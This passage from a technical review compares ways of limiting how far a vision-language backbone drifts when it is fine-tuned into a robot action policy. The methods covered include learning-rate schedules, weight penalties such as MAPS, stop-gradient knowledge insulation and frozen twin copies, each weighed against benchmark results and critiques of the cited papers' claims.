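The poor results of full training in Huang and colleagues' set-up therefore need explaining. The size of the language model is an unlikely cause, because their fully trained OpenVLA-OFT, with 7 billion parameters, reached only 23.0% on the same tasks. Predicting continuous movements with a simple network isn't enough to cause the poor results either, since *VLM4VLA*'s policies do that too.

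MiniVLA-VQ has the same backbone and did far better with everything trainable, so freezing both of its encoders would be a fairer test. If success then fell, the earlier gain would seem to come from a weak baseline. If it rose again, something about this backbone or its training would favour frozen vision.

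## Can the constraint be graded from layer to layer?

A developer can let some layers of a VLM change more than others, instead of freezing each layer or training it freely. Parts of the model can have different learning rates, start training at different times, be pulled more or less strongly towards their old weights, or go without adapters. One graded method raised the success rate on a real robot arm from 40.0% to 72.5%. Its gains in simulation were mostly small, and freezing a single vision encoder did about as well there.

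### Separate learning rates

Most VLA developers train with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. With learning rate α, it changes the weight by

Δθ = −α m/√v

If the gradient is the same at every step, m/√v is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by the learning rate α each time. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight moves less. Over a run, a weight can therefore move by at most roughly the sum of the learning rates.

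*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) fully fine-tunes π0 on LIBERO with a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the rate falls from there to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ along a cosine curve over 60,000 steps. The average of such a curve is the midpoint between its ends, so the sum is

60,000 × (2.5 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶)/2 ≈ 0.83

With a tenfold lower rate, the bound is 0.083. Both bounds are loose for a matrix whose weights are around 0.02 in size, because a weight reaches the bound only if every step moves it in the same direction. If each step's direction were random, a weight would typically move by the square root of the sum of the squared rates, about 0.004, or 0.0004 at the lower rate.

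A low learning rate slows drift but sets no fixed limit on it. Training ten times as long at the lower rate brings the bound back to 0.83. When the action loss is the only loss, scaling it down is no substitute for lowering the learning rate, because m and √v shrink together and the steps stay almost the same size.

Robot developers often give the backbone a lower learning rate than the action expert. In their MolmoAct2 runs, Hancock and colleagues used peak rates of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the action expert, 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the language model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the vision encoder and projector. The language model's learning rates sum to about 1.2 over the 300,000 steps, more than in the π0 example despite the lower peak. All the conditions they compared used the same rates, so their comparison doesn't test the effect of the split.

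*Rho* (2026), which describes a policy mainly for two-armed robots, pretrains the backbone at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the new action modules at 1 × 10⁻⁴, a rate 100 times higher. It tested four rates for the action modules, then adapted each model to RoboEval, a simulated benchmark with eight tasks. Success was 67.3% at 1 × 10⁻⁴, 64.1% at half that rate and 63.3% at twice that rate. The backbone's rate stayed fixed, so the results don't show whether it needed to be so low.

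*Rho* also drops the split in learning rates when it adapts the policy to a particular task. Every trainable weight has a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the training data no longer include questions about images. One step of adaptation can move a backbone weight as far as a hundred steps of pretraining, so the low backbone rate protects the VLM only during pretraining.

*π_RL* (2025) varied the learning rate when it fine-tuned π0 with reinforcement learning on LIBERO's long tasks, using rank-32 adapters in the VLM and a fully trainable action expert. To keep training stable, it had to lower the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ and halve the number of updates, which together cut the sum of the learning rates over all updates tenfold. The policy then learned about as well as one with a frozen VLM, so adapting the VLM brought no clear benefit.

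Learning rates can also vary from layer to layer within the backbone. *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (2018), which introduced ULMFiT, argued that layers holding different kinds of information should change to different extents. In the version that *Offensive Language Identification in Low-resourced Code-mixed Dravidian languages using Pseudo-labeling* (2021) describes, each layer's learning rate is the rate of the layer above it divided by 2.6. This reduction is far too steep for a deep model. In PaliGemma's 18-layer language model, the first layer's rate would be about 11 million times lower than the last layer's, so the first layer would be effectively frozen.

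In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a gentler factor of 0.9 in car-driving planners. In PaliGemma2's 26 language layers, the first layer's learning rate would be about 7% of the last layer's. The average error in the planned path was 4.53 metres in one new city, compared with 4.62 metres when LoRA adapters in all layers had the same rate. The paper describes deeper layers as changing less, but its formula gives them higher rates, so it is unclear which version produced the result.

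### Training the new parts first

ULMFiT also introduced gradual unfreezing. *Large Scale Legal Text Classification Using Transformer Models* (2020) describes this as starting training with all but the last few layers frozen, then gradually unfreezing earlier layers, moving back towards the input. The idea is that later layers are more specific to the task and need more change.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) supports a shorter version with only two stages, for a different reason. Suppose a pretrained layer computes h = Wx and a new output layer, or head, predicts Bh. If e is the error in the prediction, the gradient for the pretrained weights is

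∂L/∂W = Bᵀe xᵀ

A new head has random values in B, so the early updates move the features in directions that suit those random values. Training the head alone first, known as linear probing, gives B useful values before any pretrained weight changes. With Adam, smaller errors don't directly shrink the steps, but once the head fits the data, the remaining gradients tend to change sign from batch to batch and partly cancel.

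On ten out-of-distribution image datasets, this two-stage method averaged 68.9%, compared with 59.3% for fine-tuning everything from the start and 66.2% for training only the head. But Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, later found no gain from it on altered versions of ImageNet. When they fine-tuned PaliGemma with LoRA on one VQA dataset, the first stage lowered its score on reading text in photos from 42.1% to 31.4%. PaliGemma's output layer already produces words, so there was probably no random head to guard against.

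The original argument applies much better to an action expert that starts from random weights, and several robot policies now train the expert first. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) freezes the VLM for 40,000 steps while the expert trains at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, then trains the whole model for 200,000 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even if the second rate decays to nearly zero, its sum over those 200,000 steps is about 2. The initial freeze therefore protects the backbone from the random expert's gradients, but the backbone can still drift considerably after it is unfrozen.

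*MolmoAct2* (2026) follows a similar order and tests how much the final unfreezing matters. Training only the action expert gave an average success rate of 93.05% on LIBERO, while *Rho* lists 97.2% for the full recipe. LoRA came close to full fine-tuning but lost 2.8 points on the long tasks. These results favor unfreezing the backbone eventually, but they don't show that waiting helps. Testing that would require comparison with a policy that has the same total training and a backbone that is trainable from the first step.

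*APT* (2026) also avoids starting with a randomly initialized expert, by training the expert on images and actions before attaching the VLM. The expert retained more of this earlier training when the VLM's features entered through a learned gate or came only from the last layer than when they entered at every attention layer, as in π0.

### Pulling weights back towards their old values

A penalty can do what a learning rate can't, which is to resist drift more strongly the further a weight has moved. The simplest one, L2-SP, adds the squared distance from the pretrained weights θ₀ to the ordinary loss:

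L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

In Tian and colleagues' implementation, the optimizer first takes an ordinary Adam step to θ̃ and then moves part of the way back:

θ ← θ̃ − λα(θ̃ − θ₀)

If Adam pushes a weight outwards by α at every step, the pull grows until it cancels the push at a distance of about 1/λ, and longer training doesn't move the weight any further.

The weakness of L2-SP is that λ is the same for every layer. A high value prevents the model from learning the task, while a low one hardly restrains it. Tian and colleagues therefore designed selective projection decay, which decides separately for each layer at each step whether to apply the pull:

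1. Take an ordinary Adam step from θ_old to θ̃.
2. Calculate c = −gᵀ(θ_old − θ₀), where g is the layer's current gradient. If c is negative, following the gradient alone would take the layer back towards its pretrained weights.
3. If c is negative but the step still took the layer further away, which Adam's momentum can cause, pull it back:

θ ← θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀), with r = (γ_new − γ_old)/γ_new

Here γ_old and γ_new are the layer's distances from θ₀ before and after the Adam step. The distance after the pull is γ_new − λ(γ_new − γ_old). If a step increases the distance from 1.00 to 1.02, the pull reduces it to 1.01 when λ is 0.5, to 1.00 when λ is 1, and to 0.96 when λ is 3.

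This rule sets no fixed limit either. If the action loss keeps pulling a layer outwards, c stays positive and the rule doesn't resist the change, even if it is destroying the model's ability to answer questions. The rule resists movement that no longer helps the new task, whether or not that movement harms old knowledge.

Tian and colleagues compared the two methods on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned it to classify clip art and tested it on images in four other styles, including photographs and sketches.

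| Method | Distance from old weights | Accuracy on clip art | Accuracy on other styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.59 | 79.9% | 41.3% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 | 27.3% | 14.9% |
| Selective projection decay, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.7% | 45.3% |
| Selective projection decay, λ = 2.1 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 45.7% |

They emphasize that with their method, a smaller distance went with higher accuracy on the other styles (correlation −0.96). But the two models at a distance of 0.34 differ in accuracy by about four points, so the total distance can't be the only cause. It also matters which weights moved and in which directions.

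Another experiment tested pixel-by-pixel labelling on images with fog, blur and other corruptions. The average overlap with the correct labels was 44.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 54.5% with layer-wise learning rates, 56.7% with L2-SP and 60.1% with selective projection decay. The gains were much smaller with PaliGemma. Selective projection decay, which pulls LoRA adapters towards zero, raised its score from 86.3% to 87.4% on the training dataset's own test and from 48.3% to 50.1% on questions that need outside knowledge.

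### MAPS: a stronger pull on vision than on language

Huang and colleagues adapted selective projection decay to VLAs after their experiments with freezing. Some of the same researchers had already published a version with trainable layer-wise projections (Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*). MAPS instead fixes the strength in advance. It arranges the layers in order from DINOv2 through SigLIP and the projector to the end of the language model, and gives layer k of K the strength

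λ_k = λ_max(1 − (k − 1)/(K − 1))

MAPS applies the constraint at full strength to the first layer of DINOv2, at half strength to a layer halfway along, and not at all to the last language layer. The action head and other new parts train without the constraint because they have no pretrained weights to stay close to. MAPS adds no trainable parameters, but with full fine-tuning it needs an extra copy of the pretrained weights in memory.

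The largest gains came on a real Franka arm. Starting from a VLM, Huang and colleagues trained MiniVLA-OFT on 150 demonstrations for each of four tasks, once with ordinary fine-tuning and once with MAPS. They ran ten trials per task with familiar objects and ten with a change, such as a different can or a block at a new height.

| Task | Familiar, ordinary | Familiar, MAPS | Changed, ordinary | Changed, MAPS |
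|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a can | 30% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Stack blocks | 30% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Stack cups | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Close a laptop | 100% | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Average success rose from 40.0% to 72.5% with the familiar objects. The paper reports a rise from 22.5% to 52.5% with the changed objects, but the ordinary policy's four scores there average 25.0%, so the gain is 27.5 points, not 30. With 40 trials per average, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 12 to 53 points with the familiar objects and 7 to 48 with the changed ones. The real uncertainty is probably greater because each task had only two object layouts.

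More than half of the gain with familiar objects comes from the cups. The ordinary policy picked up the first cup in two of ten trials, while the MAPS policy did so in eight. Huang and colleagues think the ordinary policy had overfitted to its 600 demonstrations, so that even small natural variations could make it fail. The gain may therefore come as much from better motor learning with little data as from knowledge kept from the VLM. They did not test the policies on visual question answering, which would help separate these two explanations.

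In simulation, the results depend heavily on the policy. The table shows success rates in per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and then with MAPS.

| Policy | SimplerEnv, familiar | SimplerEnv, unfamiliar | LIBERO-90 | Four unseen LIBERO suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA-VQ | 44.0 → 42.5 | 32.9 → 34.4 | 79.0 → 82.0 | 0.0 → 4.8 |
| MiniVLA-OFT | 13.5 → 30.0 | 8.9 → 35.8 | 91.0 → 91.0 | 4.8 → 7.0 |
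| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0 → 23.0 | 8.7 → 17.1 | 92.0 → 90.0 | 5.0 → 5.5 |
| VLA-Adapter | not given | not given | 83.0 → 88.0 | 2.5 → 4.8 |

No policy succeeded in more than 7% of trials on the unseen LIBERO suites. With 400 trials each, only MiniVLA-VQ's improvement there, from no successes to 19, is clearly more than chance. On CALVIN, MAPS raised the average number of tasks completed, out of five, by 0.7 for MiniVLA-OFT and 0.1 for OpenVLA-OFT. MiniVLA-OFT gained a lot on SimplerEnv, but its result with ordinary fine-tuning was unusually weak. OpenVLA-OFT may have gained less because its rank-32 LoRA adapters already restricted its updates.

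Comparison with a uniform pull suggests that the grading contributes to the improvement. On SimplerEnv, MiniVLA-OFT with the same pull in every layer scored 26.5% on familiar tasks and 13.6% on unfamiliar ones, the latter well below MAPS. On LIBERO-90, VLA-Adapter reached 51% with a uniform strength of 3, but 88% when the strength fell linearly from 3 to zero. A strong pull on the language model evidently stops it from learning to control the robot.

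In the main LIBERO results, the scores for a uniform pull match those for the linear schedule with a strength of 3 on every suite, so one of the two entries may be mislabelled. Huang and colleagues also compared nine combinations of schedule and strength on the same unseen suites they use for the final result, which favors the winning combination. They tried constant, cosine and linear schedules, but none that constrains the language model more tightly than the vision encoders. Their case for constraining the vision encoders more tightly comes from their freezing experiments.

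In the freezing experiments, the simpler method of training everything except DINOv2 brought MiniVLA-OFT on SimplerEnv and VLA-Adapter on LIBERO close to their results with MAPS. MAPS did better than keeping one frozen and one trainable vision encoder when MiniVLA-VQ was tested on LIBERO. The model scored 82% on familiar tasks and 4.8% on unseen ones with MAPS, compared with 75% and 2.8% with the two encoders.

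### Returning the vision encoders to their old weights

MAPS holds the vision encoders back during robot training, whereas ReVLA lets them change and then undoes the change. Dey and colleagues started from the finished OpenVLA and blended the weights of its two vision encoders with those from before robot training:

θ = (1 − α)θ_OpenVLA + αθ_original

Here α is the share of the original weights, not the learning rate. It rose from 0 to 1 in ten increments over 100,000 training steps. During this time, the encoders received no gradient, while the rest of the policy learned from Google Robot demonstrations and adjusted to the changing features. At the end, the encoders gave exactly the same outputs for an image as in the original VLM, so old probes on those outputs would work again. The language model kept its robot training.

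The researchers compared this with restoring both encoders at once and with ordinary further training on the same data. They tested all the policies on picking up a can in simulation, then in 216 trials with a pear, a mustard bottle or a tomato can.

| Policy | Can, realistic scenes | Can, varied scenes | Unfamiliar objects grasped | Unfamiliar objects lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.7% | 53.0% | 34.8% | 16.2% |
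| OpenVLA, trained further | 36.1% | 36.1% | 31.7% | 13.5% |
| Encoders restored at once | 54.4% | 41.7% | 49.5% | 28.7% |
| Encoders restored gradually | 60.0% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 27.8% |

Restoring the encoders doubled the rate at which the policy lifted unfamiliar objects, compared with training the same policy further. It is less certain whether the change has to be gradual. The two restored policies lifted objects about equally often, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their grasping rates runs from −1 to 18 points. Restoring only DINOv2 produced most of the improvement, with a lift rate of 25.9%.

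These results are surprising because ReVLA ends with the original encoders, and freezing those encoders badly hurt a policy in other experiments. The difference may be that ReVLA's language model had already learned robot control during OpenVLA's training and then had 100,000 more steps to adapt to the original features, while a language model that starts from a plain VLM has to learn both at once. The test was also narrow, since every trial involved picking up a single object.

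### Placing adapters only in chosen layers

A developer can also decide layer by layer where to put adapters. Cui and colleagues chose the layers with a causal score. They studied VLMs that had learned to plan a car's path in one city and did worse in another. For pairs of matching scenes, they patched the old city's activations into the new city's run, one layer at a time and separately for image and text tokens. The score is how many metres the planned path moved, averaged over 100 pairs.

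Layers with a high image score get adapters on their attention matrices only, trained with a loss that makes the average image activations from the two cities more alike. Other layers with a high text score get rank-16 adapters on all their matrices and learn from recorded drives. The rest stay frozen, which meant the last 17 of 28 layers in Qwen2-VL but only the last of 26 layers in PaliGemma2.

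The table gives the average error in metres for planners that learned in Boston and then drove in Singapore.

| Method | LFM2-VL | Qwen2-VL | PaliGemma2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.45 |
| LoRA in every layer | 4.28 | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Last layers frozen, LoRA in the others | 4.31 | 4.73 | 4.50 |
| LoRA in a hand-picked group of layers | 4.27 | 4.70 | 4.32 |
| Layers chosen by the causal score | 4.25 | 4.63 | 4.19 |

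The third method froze the same layers as the causal score did. In Qwen2-VL, LoRA in the first 11 layers therefore worked as well as LoRA in all 28. The causal score's remaining lead must come from how it treats the earlier layers, and a hand-picked group of layers did almost as well. Unlike the other methods in the table, the new method also used unlabelled images from the new city. The images alone don't explain its lead, since adding the same kind of alignment to LoRA in every layer slightly increased the error.

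The lead did not hold for Qwen2-VL on a second pair of cities, where the unadapted planner had a lower error than the adapted one (4.95 metres against 4.98). In an ablation, choosing the layers at random widened the gap in error between the old and new cities by 0.36 to 0.40 metres. But the gap for the full method with LFM2-VL is 2.37 metres in the ablation and 3.15 metres in the main results, a larger difference than the effect of choosing layers at random.

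Cui and colleagues also overstate the precision of the score. They calculate that 100 pairs of scenes are enough to estimate it to within 0.6 metres with 95% confidence, but their formula gives 2.7 metres, which is more than the whole range of scores. The formula assumes the worst case, so the true error may be much smaller. A second dataset provides better evidence that the score is reliable, as it led to the same groups of layers in two models and a difference of at most one layer in Qwen2-VL.

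Freezing the late layers is the opposite of what MAPS recommends, but the two tasks differ. The driving planners could already write out a path, and the new city mainly changed the camera images. When a plain VLM is trained to control a robot, its outputs have to change as well, and the late layers produce them. A developer can't use the causal score to choose layers at that stage, because it measures how much a planned path moves and a plain VLM doesn't produce one yet.

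## How do these options compare with stopping the gradient altogether?

Stopping the gradient prevents the action expert's gradients from changing the backbone, but it doesn't freeze the backbone. In the recipe that made the method popular, other losses still train the backbone and can change its weights as much as full fine-tuning does. Two studies compare a stopped gradient with LoRA on the same model and data, but the results of neither show conclusively which is better.

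### How knowledge insulation works

Physical Intelligence published the recipe in May 2025 and called it knowledge insulation. Driess and colleagues train the backbone and the action expert at the same time, on different versions of the same demonstrations:

1. A tokenizer called FAST turns each chunk of actions into discrete tokens. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes a smooth movement with a few numbers, then rounds those numbers and merges common combinations into single tokens.
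2. The backbone learns to predict these tokens one after another. It also trains on web data, such as captions, questions about images and object locations.
3. The expert learns to produce continuous actions by flow matching. It reads the backbone's keys and values in every attention layer, but through a stop-gradient.
4. A mask stops the expert from reading the FAST tokens, which would give away the actions it has to predict.
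5. On the robot, only the expert generates actions. This avoids the delay of writing out FAST tokens, which takes about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement.

Driess and colleagues argue that stopping the expert's gradient makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions. With no other loss, stopping the gradient would freeze the backbone. Training the backbone on web data alone may not be enough, since Hancock and colleagues' policies did poorly when their VLMs learned only from questions about images.

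### Why the expert's gradient is zero

Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, which introduces a dataset and policy for two-armed robots, give a short derivation. Let K and V be the backbone's keys and values in one layer, and let Qₐ, Kₐ and Vₐ be the expert's own queries, keys and values. Leaving out the mask, the expert's attention computes

output = softmax(Qₐ[sg(K); Kₐ]ᵀ/√d) [sg(V); Vₐ]

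The semicolon joins two lists of tokens, and d is the length of each key. The stop-gradient sg returns its input unchanged, so the policy computes the same actions with or without it. During the backward pass, however, its derivative is zero. For any backbone weight θ, the chain rule gives

∂output/∂θ = ∂output/∂sg(K) · ∂sg(K)/∂θ + ∂output/∂sg(V) · ∂sg(V)/∂θ = 0

because ∂sg(K)/∂θ and ∂sg(V)/∂θ are both zero. The expert's queries in later layers depend on its outputs in earlier ones, but those layers have stop-gradients too, so this doesn't open another path. The flow-matching loss depends only on the expert's outputs, and its gradient for every backbone weight is therefore zero.

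The FAST tokens pass through the backbone itself and never meet a stop-gradient. Their loss still reaches every trainable backbone weight.

### The original ablations

Driess and colleagues removed one component at a time and tested the policies on real robots, with ten attempts per task. They show most of the results in charts.

| What trains the backbone | Result |
|---|---|
| Action tokens and web data (the full recipe) | Best at clearing a table and at putting objects in a drawer |
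| Action tokens only | Slightly worse at clearing a table; worse at following instructions about unfamiliar objects |
| Action tokens, web data and the expert's gradient | Good at clearing a table after training on one kind of robot; worse after training on many |
| Action tokens and the expert's gradient | Followed instructions less well |
| The expert's gradient only (π0) | Often ignored instructions; needed 7.5 times as many training steps |
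| Nothing (frozen backbone) | 0% at folding shirts |

Training on web data and stopping the gradient each improved language following, and removing web data hurt most when the expert's gradient could reach the backbone. Web data seems to matter most for unfamiliar objects. Kadam and Parsa report a similar pattern in π0.5's ablations, where web data helped with objects missing from the robot data but had no statistically significant effect on overall task success.

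The faster training probably comes from the action tokens rather than the stop-gradient, since π0-FAST, which trains on tokens alone, learned just as quickly. Predicting both kinds of action adds about 20% to the computation. If that increase applies to each step and training needs 7.5 times fewer steps, the total computation is about a sixth of π0's.

The full recipe has little or no advantage over π0 on standard benchmarks. It scored 0.55 ± 0.09 on tabletop tasks with the DROID robot set-up, compared with 0.49 ± 0.09 for π0. Both average about 94% on the four main LIBERO suites.

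### The stop-gradient on its own

Choghari and colleagues isolated the effect of the stop-gradient better. They started from π0.5 and trained four policies on the same robot data, all with FAST tokens and flow matching. Two of the policies had a stop-gradient and two did not. In each pair, one policy was also trained to generate its next subtask as text, such as "pick up plate". The table gives success rates from 25 trials on each of six tasks.

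| Policy | Familiar tasks | Partly familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient, subtasks | 52% | 8% | 24% | 28.0% |
| No stop-gradient, subtasks | 54% | 8% | 12% | 24.7% |
| Stop-gradient, no subtasks | 56% | 12% | 10% | 26.0% |
| No stop-gradient, no subtasks | 38% | 6% | 8% | 17.3% |

They conclude that both subtask training and insulation are necessary to keep general knowledge, but the results don't support a claim that strong. Averaged over both pairs, the stop-gradient raised success from 21% to 27%, and the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about −1 to 13 percentage points. The experiment also can't measure how much harm a randomly initialized expert does, because π0.5 already had a trained one.

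### The backbone still moves

With learning rate η and plain gradient descent, the backbone's update without a stop-gradient is

Δθ = −η(∇L_tokens + α∇L_flow)

where α is the weight given to the flow-matching loss. The stop-gradient removes the second term and leaves the first. With Adam, the steps may not even get smaller, because Adam rescales whatever gradient remains. Insulation therefore changes the direction in which the backbone drifts, but sets no limit on the distance.

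OpenVLA has no action expert whose gradient could be blocked, yet it scores zero on most VQA benchmarks, which shows how much damage a token loss can do. FAST tokens may do less harm than OpenVLA's tokens, and training on web data encourages the backbone to retain its older abilities, but neither guarantees that it will retain them.

The policy in *LabVLA* (2026), built on Qwen3-VL-4B for use in scientific laboratories, has the same arrangement. The flow-matching gradient is blocked from reaching the VLM, but the losses on FAST tokens and text annotations still train it. A probe fitted on the original Qwen model could therefore fail on this policy, just as it could after full fine-tuning.

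### Was π0.5 insulated?

π0.5 looks like a natural test, because *Actions as Language* found that it did poorly on VQA. But the published π0.5 recipe did not include a stop-gradient. According to Driess and colleagues, the expert added in its second stage trained jointly with the backbone. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) also describes an end-to-end gradient in π0.5, and lists π0.5-KI and π0.6 as the insulated versions.

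It is unclear from these accounts how Physical Intelligence trained the downloadable weights, which could come from a later, insulated run. Choghari and colleagues report that the version of π0.5 in LeRobot did not support insulation, so they had to add it. This doesn't show how the weights were trained. Developers who fine-tuned π0.5 with that version and left the backbone trainable, however, therefore let the expert's gradient reach the backbone.

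The low VQA scores therefore don't prove that insulation failed. If the downloadable weights came from the published recipe, the damage could have occurred in the token stage, the joint stage or both. If they came from an insulated run, the scores would show that a model can still be poor at answering questions after training with both a stopped gradient and web data.

### LoRA and a stopped gradient on the same model

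In *AEGIS*, Singh (2026) compared the two methods on PaliGemma2-3B. Singh trained each model on LIBERO demonstrations for 1,500 steps, without web data and with the vision encoder frozen. Each model was then tested on 5,000 questions from OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge.

| Training | Backbone learning rate | OK-VQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (original VLM) | – | 60.15% |
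| Full fine-tuning of the language model | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.36% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 59.32% |
| Stopped gradient with FAST tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 59.61% |
| AEGIS | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 60.23% |

The scores for LoRA and the stopped gradient differ by 0.3 points, less than the standard deviation of either. The stopped-gradient model also had a learning rate four times lower, which could account for its lead. That model still lost about half a point, even though it received no gradient from the expert.

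These models had seen only 12,000 training examples, so a full training run could do much more damage. Accuracy may also understate the change. On a separate set of 100 questions, full fine-tuning raised the loss from 0.39 to 0.78 and LoRA raised it to 0.51.

Singh ran no robot trials, but found that the expert's error on continuous actions was higher when the gradient was stopped. Singh attributes this to a frozen backbone. However, the backbone was still learning from FAST tokens, so the lower learning rate is another possible cause.

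Singh's own method, AEGIS, blocks only part of the gradient. Before training, it records the mean and variance of each layer's activations on 3,000 VQA examples. During training, it calculates the gradient g of the action loss and the gradient r of the activations' distance from those records. When the two conflict (g·r < 0), it removes the conflicting part:

g′ = g − (g·r/‖r‖²)r

This keeps a very small step of plain gradient descent from increasing the distance. Singh trained with a version of AdamW, which rescales the update to each weight separately, so AEGIS doesn't strictly guarantee even that. AEGIS also made training about 40% slower.

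*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* includes tests on real and simulated robots, but it tested a stopped gradient only in simulation. It trained VLA-Adapter on LIBERO in several ways, then tested the policies on LIBERO-Plus and on LIBERO-PRO, which rewords instructions and swaps objects or their positions.

| Training | PRO, reworded | PRO, new objects | PRO, new positions | LIBERO-Plus |
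|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with the action gradient | 91.1% | 89.6% | 2.3% | 85.1% |
| LoRA with a stopped gradient, FAST tokens and web data | 53.6% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 72.4% |
| Frozen backbone | 56.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 59.9% |

Letting the action gradient through gave the better robot policy overall. However, the stop-gradient may not explain the insulated version's weaker result, because that version also used a quarter of its samples for web data and had to learn FAST tokens within 10,000 steps. It was also the researchers' own reimplementation, on a much smaller VLM than the one Driess and colleagues used.

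The fall in success with reworded instructions is surprising, since Driess and colleagues found that insulation improved language following. Stopping the gradient doesn't necessarily cause such a fall. In the same tests, a policy called LAP succeeded with 93.2% of the reworded instructions. LAP also blocks the expert's gradient, but its backbone learns to describe movements in words. LAP is a larger model, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

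LoRA's robot performance came with a large loss of knowledge. With rank-64 adapters and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the policy lost 94% of its accuracy on GQA, a VQA test about objects and their relations. The paper's own method, Anchor-Align, penalizes differences between the backbone's activations and those of a frozen copy, and also trains the backbone to name the direction of each movement. It kept about 65% of the original accuracy and scored 90.3% on LIBERO-Plus. Each of its training steps took 1.64 seconds, compared with 1.28 for plain LoRA and 2.50 for the insulated version with web data.

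### A frozen copy beside a trainable one

TwinBrainVLA avoids the choice between preserving the VLM and adapting it by using two copies. Yu and colleagues freeze one copy and train the other, which also receives the robot's joint positions. In each layer, the trainable copy attends to both sets of keys and values:

K = [sg(K_frozen); K_trainable], V = [sg(V_frozen); V_trainable]

The frozen copy of the VLM never attends to the trainable copy, so it still supplies the original features. The trainable copy's output goes to an action expert, and the only loss is flow matching, so this copy can forget as much as any other fully fine-tuned VLM.

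The frozen copy raised success on SimplerEnv with both VLMs they tested:

| Design | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One trainable VLM | 52.5% | 55.2% |
| Two trainable VLMs | 49.0% | 58.8% |
| One frozen and one trainable VLM | 58.4% | 64.5% |

The comparison with two trainable VLMs is the most informative because it holds model size constant. Extra size alone helped little. A single Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters reached only 44.8%, and a single Qwen3-VL with 8 billion reached 56.3%.

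The frozen copy's contribution is less clear. Most of the gain over a single VLM came from stacking blocks with Qwen2.5-VL, where success rose from 9.3% to 31.5%, and from putting an eggplant in a basket with Qwen3-VL, where it rose from 54.2% to 79.1%. If general visual knowledge were responsible, one might expect the two models to improve on the same tasks.

TwinBrainVLA also did better on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 tabletop tasks. It reached 54.6% with Qwen3-VL, compared with 47.8% for a similar policy with one VLM. On the real Franka arm, it put a block of a familiar colour in the box in 28 of 30 trials, compared with 22 for the single-VLM policy. With a block of a new colour, it succeeded in 15 trials, compared with 9, but this gain could be due to chance. When told to put all the blocks in the box, it succeeded only three times.

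The main drawback is that the robot has to run two VLMs. Linking them only at every third layer may reduce the computation slightly, and it scored 57.4% and 66.7% on SimplerEnv, about the same as linking every layer. Yu and colleagues also trained a single VLM to imitate the trainable copy's features. This did better than ordinary training, which suggests that some of the benefit can be kept without the second VLM.

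### The options side by side

Only freezing guarantees that probes trained before fine-tuning will keep working, and only on activations whose inputs are also unchanged. The performance column compares each method with full fine-tuning where a test exists.

| Method | Which losses reach which weights | Guaranteed limit on drift | Effect on robot performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | The action loss reaches every weight | None | The baseline |
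| Lower backbone learning rate | The action loss reaches every weight, in smaller steps | Roughly the sum of the learning rates for each weight, which is too loose to protect knowledge | Unclear, because robot studies have not isolated it |
| LoRA | The action loss reaches the adapters and any parts trained in full | The rank of each matrix's change, but not its size | From no clear loss to about half the success rate at rank 32 |
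| Frozen early layers | The action loss reaches only the later layers and the action module | No drift in the frozen layers if everything that feeds them is frozen; none later | From a gain of 8 points to complete failure |
| Frozen backbone | The action loss reaches only the action module and any added tokens | No drift in the weights, or in image and text activations that added tokens can't affect | From a loss of a few points to complete failure |
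| Stopped gradient with token losses | Flow matching reaches the expert; action tokens and web data train the backbone | None | Better in Driess and colleagues' robot tests; worse than LoRA on VLA-Adapter |
| Frozen copy beside a trainable one | The action loss reaches the trainable copy and the expert | No drift in the frozen copy; none for the trainable one | 6 to 9 points better on SimplerEnv, but the robot must run two VLMs |
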